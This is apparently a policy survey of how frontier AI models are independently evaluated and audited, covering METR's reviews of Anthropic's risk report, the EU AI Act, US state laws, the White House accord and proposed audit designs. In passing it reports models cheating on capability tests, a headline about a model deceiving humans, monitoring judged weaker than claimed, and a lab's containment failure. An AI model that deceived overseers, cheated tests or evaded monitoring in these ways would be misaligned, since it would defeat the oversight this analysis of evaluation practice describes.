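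The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on a chain of claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

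In October, METR published its review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so this isn't an example of deep access, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. Their conclusion therefore depends mostly on the models' limited abilities, which may not hold for later models.

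Even this limited access let Jurkovic and colleagues see examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They couldn't test the methods themselves because they had only a document to read.

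The November review, on automated AI research, was part of a much deeper investigation. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to internal data on how Anthropic develops its models. METR's account, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists measurements from both main stages of training, the computing used for training, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for future ones, and staff interviews. The investigation lasted more than 50 working days, compared with SecureBio's four.

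METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could hardly have reached that view from released models alone. As thezvi points out, the acceleration is hard to dispute only when the scores of unreleased models are included.

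METR's overall estimate, quoted by thezvi, was that progress was about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The width of that interval helps explain why METR called a crossing "plausible" and didn't claim to have shown one. METR also reported no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

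Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

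The terms of publication have varied between METR projects. The table includes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Project | What METR saw | Developer's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | The model, some of its reasoning, OpenAI's assurances | Had to approve the report | No changes to conclusions |
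| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | No right to approve the public report | No important redactions beyond those the report notes |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any of it | No redactions |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Redacted much of the key evidence |

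Anthropic had more formal power over the October review than over the November work, yet it redacted nothing in October and a great deal in November. This is probably because METR had seen far more in November that Anthropic had reason to withhold. So the public may be least able to examine the evidence behind the deepest evaluations, even when the developer has no power over the conclusions.

The November terms made up for some of this. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it, and it published a table of the key evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also said that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions of this importance. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR, could read the unredacted report and, without publishing Anthropic's secrets, say whether the evidence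 supports METR's conclusions.

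## Laws, agreements and public testing bodies

METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research all test models on terms that the developers accept. A government can change those terms by law, and the European Union and three American states have begun to do so. The US federal government still relies on voluntary promises. These were the main arrangements in December 2026:

| Arrangement | Who tests | Against what | Who sees the result | What follows from a failure |
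|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer; the EU's AI Office can also test | The Act's duties, usually by way of a Code of Practice | The AI Office | Orders to fix the problem, removal from the market, fines |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Its own published safety framework | The public, in summary | A civil penalty for breaking the law |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer; an independent auditor checks its compliance | The law and the developer's own framework | The state, and the public with redactions | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
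| US executive order, June 2026 | The government, if the developer volunteers a model | Undisclosed measures | Undisclosed | The developer can still release the model |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The developer; an outside auditor or evaluator checks its controls | The developer's own controls | A committee of the developer's board | The developer has promised to fix the problem |

### The European Union

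The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, loss of control over a model, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

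The details of testing are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which a developer can follow to show that it complies with the Act. The Code sets three standards for evaluations:

- **Internal validity.** The result reflects what the model did in the test, not a fault in the method. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol would struggle to meet this standard, because it ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how METR counted cheating.
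- **External validity.** The result holds outside the test.
- **Reproducibility.** Another team using the same data, code and settings would get a consistent result.

These standards can conflict, since a realistic test such as the App Store trial is hard to reproduce. A regulator can use them to challenge a poor test, but they do not specify what score would make a model too dangerous.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta hasn't signed. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance in another way.

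The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can act in stages. According to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), it can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

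The Office used the first of these powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that on 29 August the Office sent developers legally binding requests for information on safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. A developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, so its answers are more dependable than the brief assurances OpenAI gave METR in 2025. If the information is insufficient, the Office can then run its own evaluation of the model.

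It may not be able to do that often. The Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and METR needed eleven weeks to examine one question at one company. The unit can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help the Office decide where to look. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of July's break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post (高).

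The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, including assessments of whether certain systems meet the law's requirements. The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says only a handful of models exceed this figure today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer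 is based.

California requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. The developer chooses the tests and thresholds itself. The state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own framework or making false statements about risk. But a developer that finds a dangerous ability, reports it accurately and follows its framework has complied with the law, even if the framework is weak.

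Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit of this work, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois will require one every year from 1 January 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of such models and no financial conflicts, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor gets access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026) and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

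The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Lawyers' accounts differ on which version the state gets. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full report, while Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) says they receive the redacted one. If Illinois sees only redacted reports, it will have the same trouble as the public in checking an auditor's conclusions. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of the key evidence from METR's November review.

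The audit also has a narrow purpose. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that auditors confirm that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could find that Anthropic had applied its threshold for biological weapons as its policy describes, without asking whether a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is low enough. TechNet, a group representing technology executives, objected that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). That worry is fair if a framework is vague, but a developer could reduce it by setting its tests and pass marks in advance.

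Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law. WTOP News cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market, so a developer would gain little by treating them differently from the rest of the country.

### New measures on outside assessment

Several other measures from 2026 concern those who assess AI systems. Most use the term "independent verification organisation" for a private body that a government has approved to check these systems. In June, MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported that California legislators Jerry McNerney and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan were coordinating their bills on the subject. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed the resulting laws in September. Steptoe's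 *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a Virginia measure, and DLA Piper describes a federal draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), that would go further than either state. A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would support evaluation tools instead of regulating evaluators.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
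|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Set up a framework for verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors | Signed, September 2026 |
| Virginia's SB 384 | Has officials study whether verification organisations are feasible and what effect they would have | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Would require large developers to hire verification organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
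| Future of AI Innovation Act | Would establish AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools | Introduced in the Senate and referred to committee |

Licensing can keep out firms that are unqualified or have conflicts of interest, but it doesn't provide the remaining firms with reliable tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. If a legislature requires assessments before experts have settled these questions, it will probably get audits of paperwork, because an auditor can at least verify that a company did what it said it would do.

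### Voluntary federal testing and CAISI

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. It lets companies submit their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). It also requires federal agencies to develop benchmarks for models' cyber abilities. The order creates no licensing or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. A company can therefore decline to take part, or release a model that did badly in testing.

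The White House finalised the testing framework in August. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House didn't release the document, disclose the measures or say when companies would start using the framework. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework and develop it openly (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)), but it was still secret that month (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). The government has good reason to hide the test items, especially those about weapons, but less reason to hide its scoring methods. NIST's AITE programme, for example, keeps its data private but publishes its scoring formulas.

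Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the order gave CAISI no role, though it would have been the obvious body to run these tests. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. Later that year, it and Britain's institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. CAISI can't compel developers to take part in tests.

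The centre has since become weaker. In the autumn of 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* describes a body with no permanent head that has stopped publishing its findings on model safety. Its budget is $10 million a year, which would pay for about five trials like the $1.9 million biology study. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Outsiders can't tell which is happening unless the centre publishes its results.

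CAISI still helps to build tests, including DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with Scale AI under a partnership announced in February 2025. Its questions are realistic and could serve either good or harmful purposes. FedScoop reports that models answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially harmful, and that they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. These results reflect the models' judgement and safeguards more than their skill in chemistry.

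### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

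Each company that signed the White House AI accord promised four layers of checks. The first is a set of controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems. The second is an internal team that makes sure the controls work. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether they operate as intended. The fourth is an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text.

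The original accord had no dates, but on 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on some, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

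The accord doesn't commit anyone to an independent capability evaluation. The outsider's task is to check the company's controls, which an auditor could do by reading procedures and sampling alerts, without measuring what the model can do. Such an audit would have missed the most important part of METR's October argument about Anthropic's models, which was that their limited abilities kept the risk low.

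Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also sets no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. It names only the board committee as a recipient of the auditors' reports. The Associated Press reported that by November the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises.

Desai, the head of an assessment firm, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord's biggest gap is that it sets no qualifications for auditors. It doesn't define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A company might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks, and customers might still read the favourable report as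 an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work.

Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain business if accreditation became the norm. The criticism is still correct, because nothing in the accord would stop Anthropic from naming Accenture as its auditor, even though Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. That arrangement might well fail the Illinois rule against financial conflicts when the rule takes effect in 2028. But Desai's remedy wouldn't be enough by itself, because an accredited and fully independent firm could still lack the skill to test a leading model. Desai acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

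### Britain's institute and the International Network

Britain's AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about eight times CAISI's. The British government founded it in 2023 as a research body and said it would not be a regulator. Like METR, it has depended on developers' cooperation to test models before release. Public money makes it less dependent on the industry in other ways. AISI publishes unflattering results, including July's study of cheating, about companies whose models it hopes to test again, and it has published an account of its own containment failure.

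The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has even less formal power, and can't require anything of a developer. It links AISI, CAISSI and the EU with public bodies in Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Its members test the same models to find out where their methods differ. The first joint exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, so the institutes didn't need Meta's permission. In 2025 they ran a joint exercise on agents.

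The Network completed its first guidance document at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes papers by individual members on open questions. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous data and ways to bypass safeguards. France's advises evaluators with little time or money to start by identifying the decision the test will inform and what result would change it. That advice would also suit the American arrangements, since neither the June order nor the accord specifies what result should stop a release.

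### Official guidance and the objections to it

Three public documents now advise evaluators on how to test. None of them is binding, and two are still drafts.

NIST AI 800-2 is a guide to automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST published the first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guide is mainly for technical staff, and its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation, such as uplift studies, though NIST expects to write about more of them later.

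The second draft, NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers what happens when an organisation uses an AI system. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation starts from its own goals and builds a series of tests, called Events, that supply data on what it cares about. The method applies to any sort of AI, including older statistical models. NIST took comments from 7 August to 6 October. Because each organisation designs its own assessment, results from different organisations are unlikely to be comparable, so the method suits buyers better than regulators.

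The International Network wrote its document for outside evaluators and meant it to complement AI 800-2. It adds specific advice on elicitation and guidance on comparable settings, record-keeping and common faults.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil society groups objected that AI 800-2 contains too little about discrimination. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the Alliance describes applying the draft to language models that recommended homes to buyers, to test for steering, in which people of different races are sent to different neighbourhoods. The Alliance concluded that the most important decision is what to measure, which the evaluator chooses at the start. A model could steer buyers by race and still get full marks on a test that only checked whether the homes matched their budgets.

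The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to check whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently and whether its results are worse for some groups overall. They also want NIST to help build public benchmarks for these fields, and want evaluators to keep monitoring systems after release. Some of their advice would help evaluators in any field. In the housing trial, people reading the raw data found invented facts and broken prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The Alliance also warns that a test can stop working when a company retires the language model that grades it.

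Several of the requests go beyond what the NIST guide can do. NIST can't make voluntary guidance mandatory, and discrimination usually concerns a model's propensities rather than its capabilities. But the guide does cover how to choose an evaluation's objective, and a developer that tests only for capability can't claim to have tested for fairness.

The groups also ask NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose. NIST could do this without new legal power. For example, it could advise organisations to agree, before a test, on which results would delay a release and who could order the delay.

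## Designs for testing across society

A full system for testing AI needs people to write standards, make tests and replace those that are no longer useful, run the tests, check the evaluators, pay for the work, publish the results and act on them. People already do each of these jobs, but often with no link to those doing the others. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to offer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreigner, and the company switched both models off for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days and that, according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. CAISI, the government's own testing centre, seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the decision, but Transformer's *Making CAISI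 the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's results apparently had little influence on it.

Four proposed designs would connect these jobs in different ways. They differ most in who picks the evaluator and who pays.

### Private audits at four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private firms and nonprofits audit AI developers and state how much confidence each audit supports. It favors auditing the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one product can still give a wrong picture of the developer. For example, finding that a public chatbot is safe does not show that an internal model with wider permissions is safe.

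The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are easiest to compare by applying each to the same claim, such as a developer's statement that it has never trained a model more dangerous than the one it sells.

- **AAL-1 (limited).** One evaluation organisation or a small team tests several versions of one system and reads some internal documents. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but it has to take the developer's word about other models.
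- **AAL-2 (moderate).** Accredited auditors also interview staff, read safety documents and records of computing use, and repeat some of the developer's own tests. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting. They would miss a training run hidden in records they didn't sample.
- **AAL-3 (high).** Several auditors have continuous access to all models and the authority to examine anything. Their accounts of computing use should reveal any large undisclosed training run, provided nobody has tampered with the monitoring.
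- **AAL-4 (very high).** The auditors assume that the developer is trying to deceive them. Separate teams make unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident records from the hardware and offer rewards to whistleblowers. A new method of evasion or a compromised chip supplier could still defeat them. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

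The costs below are rough guesses from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that major investment would begin soon.

| Level | Length | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
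| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. SecureBio's four days with Astra were too short even for a typical AAL-1 audit. METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic was as long as an AAL-2 audit and had some of the same access, but it examined only one question rather than the whole company.

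An audit's conclusions would lapse when the system changed enough to undermine them. The proposal also includes an overseer that could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation. The overseer is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which has checked US financial auditors since the Enron scandal. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents. Some of these organisations would gain work if audits became routine.

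### Licensed verification organisations

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a system of licensed independent verification organisations in which no institution both makes the rules and checks its own compliance with them. For a school tutor built on a leading model, it would work roughly like this:

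1. Lawmakers decide which uses are risky enough to need outside verification, and a standards body sets minimum requirements for the evaluation.
2. A designation body licenses evaluators for particular kinds of work. A licence to test classroom tutors wouldn't cover cyberattacks.
3. The tutor's maker pays a compulsory fee into a pooled fund. Evaluators bid for the job, and an independent committee picks one.
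4. The evaluator follows the plan in its bid, which names the exact version, the methods and the evidence it needs. An arbitrator settles disputes over access.
5. The maker can fix any faults and have the tutor retested. It gets the full report, while parents and teachers get a public summary.
6. Schools, regulators and courts decide what to do about the findings.

The fund pays the evaluator for finishing agreed stages of work, whatever the verdict. The maker can't pass by withholding information, because the evaluator can then report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Each finding applies only to the version and use that the evaluator tested.

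California's new laws provide only the licensing part of such a system. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they also bar auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their design don't exist yet. A field with a few dozen evaluation organisations may struggle to staff a designation body, a fund, an arbitrator and expert review panels as well as the evaluations.

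### A clearinghouse that assigns evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect a fee from the industry, help new auditors enter the market and assign an auditor to each audit. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made government agencies less able to provide neutral technical oversight, so private auditors would do the testing and the government would oversee them.

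Having one clearinghouse both accredit auditors and assign their work is simpler than Kalkar and colleagues' design, in which one body would license evaluators and a separately governed body would assign the work. But it concentrates power, because an auditor that displeased the clearinghouse could lose both its accreditation and its assignments.

The fee would also be opt-in, so a developer with something to hide could stay out. Government buyers could reduce this problem by buying only from developers that take part. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also supports a pooled fund under independent management, partly because competitors that pool money themselves can face antitrust problems. The plan would require assessors to have a record of finding flaws in AI systems and strong internal security.

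### Public institutes and tests as a public good

A good test benefits regulators, buyers and the public, most of whom never pay the people who made it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, show with a simple model why private producers then spend too little. Society gains from more spending until an extra dollar adds only a dollar of value. A private producer that captures a share α of the value stops earlier, at the point where

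α × value of the next dollar's work = 1 dollar.

Suppose spending *I* million dollars on a test creates 20√*I* million dollars of value. The best amount for society to spend is $100 million, but a company that captures 30% of the value would maximise its profit by spending only $9 million. These figures are invented, and the model can't be used to estimate the real shortfall.

The same model explains why the bill keeps growing. It gives the usefulness of a test item as

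φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models and z is how far the item has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ peaks when difficulty matches ability. As models improve, useful items have to become harder, and fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang want public or partly public money for a steady supply of secret items, with open procedures and independent governance.

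NIST's AITE programme is a small public test of volunteered models on hidden data. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a much larger institution to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks. The laboratory would be a federally funded research centre, which can compete with industry for staff more easily than a government office.

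Public money doesn't guarantee independence from politics. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. Britain's AISI has over three times CAISI's staff and appears to have more influence in government. The reports accompanying GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI.

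### The four designs side by side

The clearinghouse's last entry is an inference from the jobs that the memo gives it.

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the criteria | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private audits | The developer, at least at first | The developer, at least at first | Laws, industry practice and the developer's own policies; an overseer sets rules for auditors | Advice on repairs; buyers, insurers or regulators may respond |
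| Licensed verification | An independent committee | Companies, through a compulsory fund | Lawmakers choose the uses; standards bodies set test requirements | Repairs and a retest; regulators or courts may act |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse, for auditors | A regulator, court or buyer would have to act |
| Public institute | The government | Mostly taxpayers | The institute | Publication or advice, unless the law gives it more power |

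None of the first three designs automatically blocks the release of a dangerous model. Rasser proposes a security review agency with legal power to impose emergency remedies. Such an agency could act on the findings of any of the three.

### Lenient auditors and captured regulators

When companies choose and pay their own evaluators, they can shop for a favourable one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues use this history to argue against letting AI developers choose their evaluators. The auditor Arthur Andersen also had a reason to please Enron, which paid it about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing.

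Brundage and colleagues accept that allowing companies to choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems. They would ban paid consulting for audit clients, standardise contracts and make staff wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. In other industries, a common warning level for dependence is when an auditor earns 10% or 15% of its annual fees from one client. There are so few leading AI developers that specialist auditors could hardly stay below that level. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

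Assigning evaluators is a stronger remedy, because a developer couldn't pick the one most likely to approve its product, though it could still object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest. The evaluator also needs a legal right of access, because an evaluator that depends on the developer's permission still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

Evaluators and regulators can also come to depend on the industry for expertise. By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its certification work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers. The regulator also lacked the expertise to understand a flawed flight-control system, and two crashes killed 346 people.

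Critics expect the same to happen to an AI agency, or expect politicians to use it for their own purposes. Rasser replies that without an agency, unvalidated claims from private companies can already drive government decisions, as June's shutdown shows. That is a good argument for having a defined process, but it doesn't show that the process would stay independent. Brundage and colleagues suggest filling much of the overseer's board with people from outside both AI and auditing, and letting several governments appoint members. CAISI answers to a single administration and has no such protection.

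### Slow standards

Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, while a formal standard can take years to change, so an auditor might certify a new model against tests that no longer challenge it. If the standard is very detailed, the developer may also train its models to pass the specified tests.

Brundage and colleagues reply that rules should keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change. Kalkar and colleagues would require only measurements that evaluators can already make, and add duties as the science improves. Evaluators would have to disclose where no reliable method exists.

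These replies make a false certificate less likely, but a regulator that needs to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might repeatedly hear that nobody has a valid test. Only research on better tests can change that, so the first three designs also need something like the fourth. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for shared methods.

### Certificates as legal shields

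A company could buy a shallow audit and use it in court to argue that it had been careful. Mondaq reports that under one of California's new laws an audit can help reduce liability for AI harms. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets companies that pass verification obtain evidence to support them in civil cases.

Supporters of such benefits want to give developers a reason to volunteer. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everybody worse off. They think protection is most justified when a user knowingly misuses a system and the developer couldn't have prevented it even with the best available safeguards.

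Kalkar and colleagues treat a finding as evidence and leave the verdict to regulators and courts. A judge could then give more weight to a thorough recent audit than to a brief one of an earlier version. This seems the safer rule, because it rewards good audits without automatically clearing audited companies of negligence.

Auditors have far less money than the companies they audit, so fear of a lawsuit could make them refuse to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues support limited protection from liability for auditors who follow established practice, as long as either the auditor or the developer remains liable for any harm.

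### What the TÜV and financial audits can teach

Product testing shows that a large inspection industry can grow when laws and customers require inspection. Brundage and colleagues report that the mark of UL, an American testing company, appears on 22 billion products a year. In the European Union, makers can certify many products themselves, but high-risk ones need approval from an accredited inspection company, known as a notified body, such as one of Germany's TÜV companies.

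TÜV certification has also failed to detect fraud, as when TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier has no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the devices, though it must act on signs that a device may not meet requirements. An AI auditor that reads only the documents a developer provides could be deceived in much the same way.

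Financial auditing shows that outsiders can routinely examine very sensitive records. Auditors, too, can be deliberately deceived. They promise reasonable assurance that accounts are sound, but much of the public believes an audit rules out fraud. Labelling AI audits by level of assurance might reduce similar misunderstanding if the public also saw the labels.

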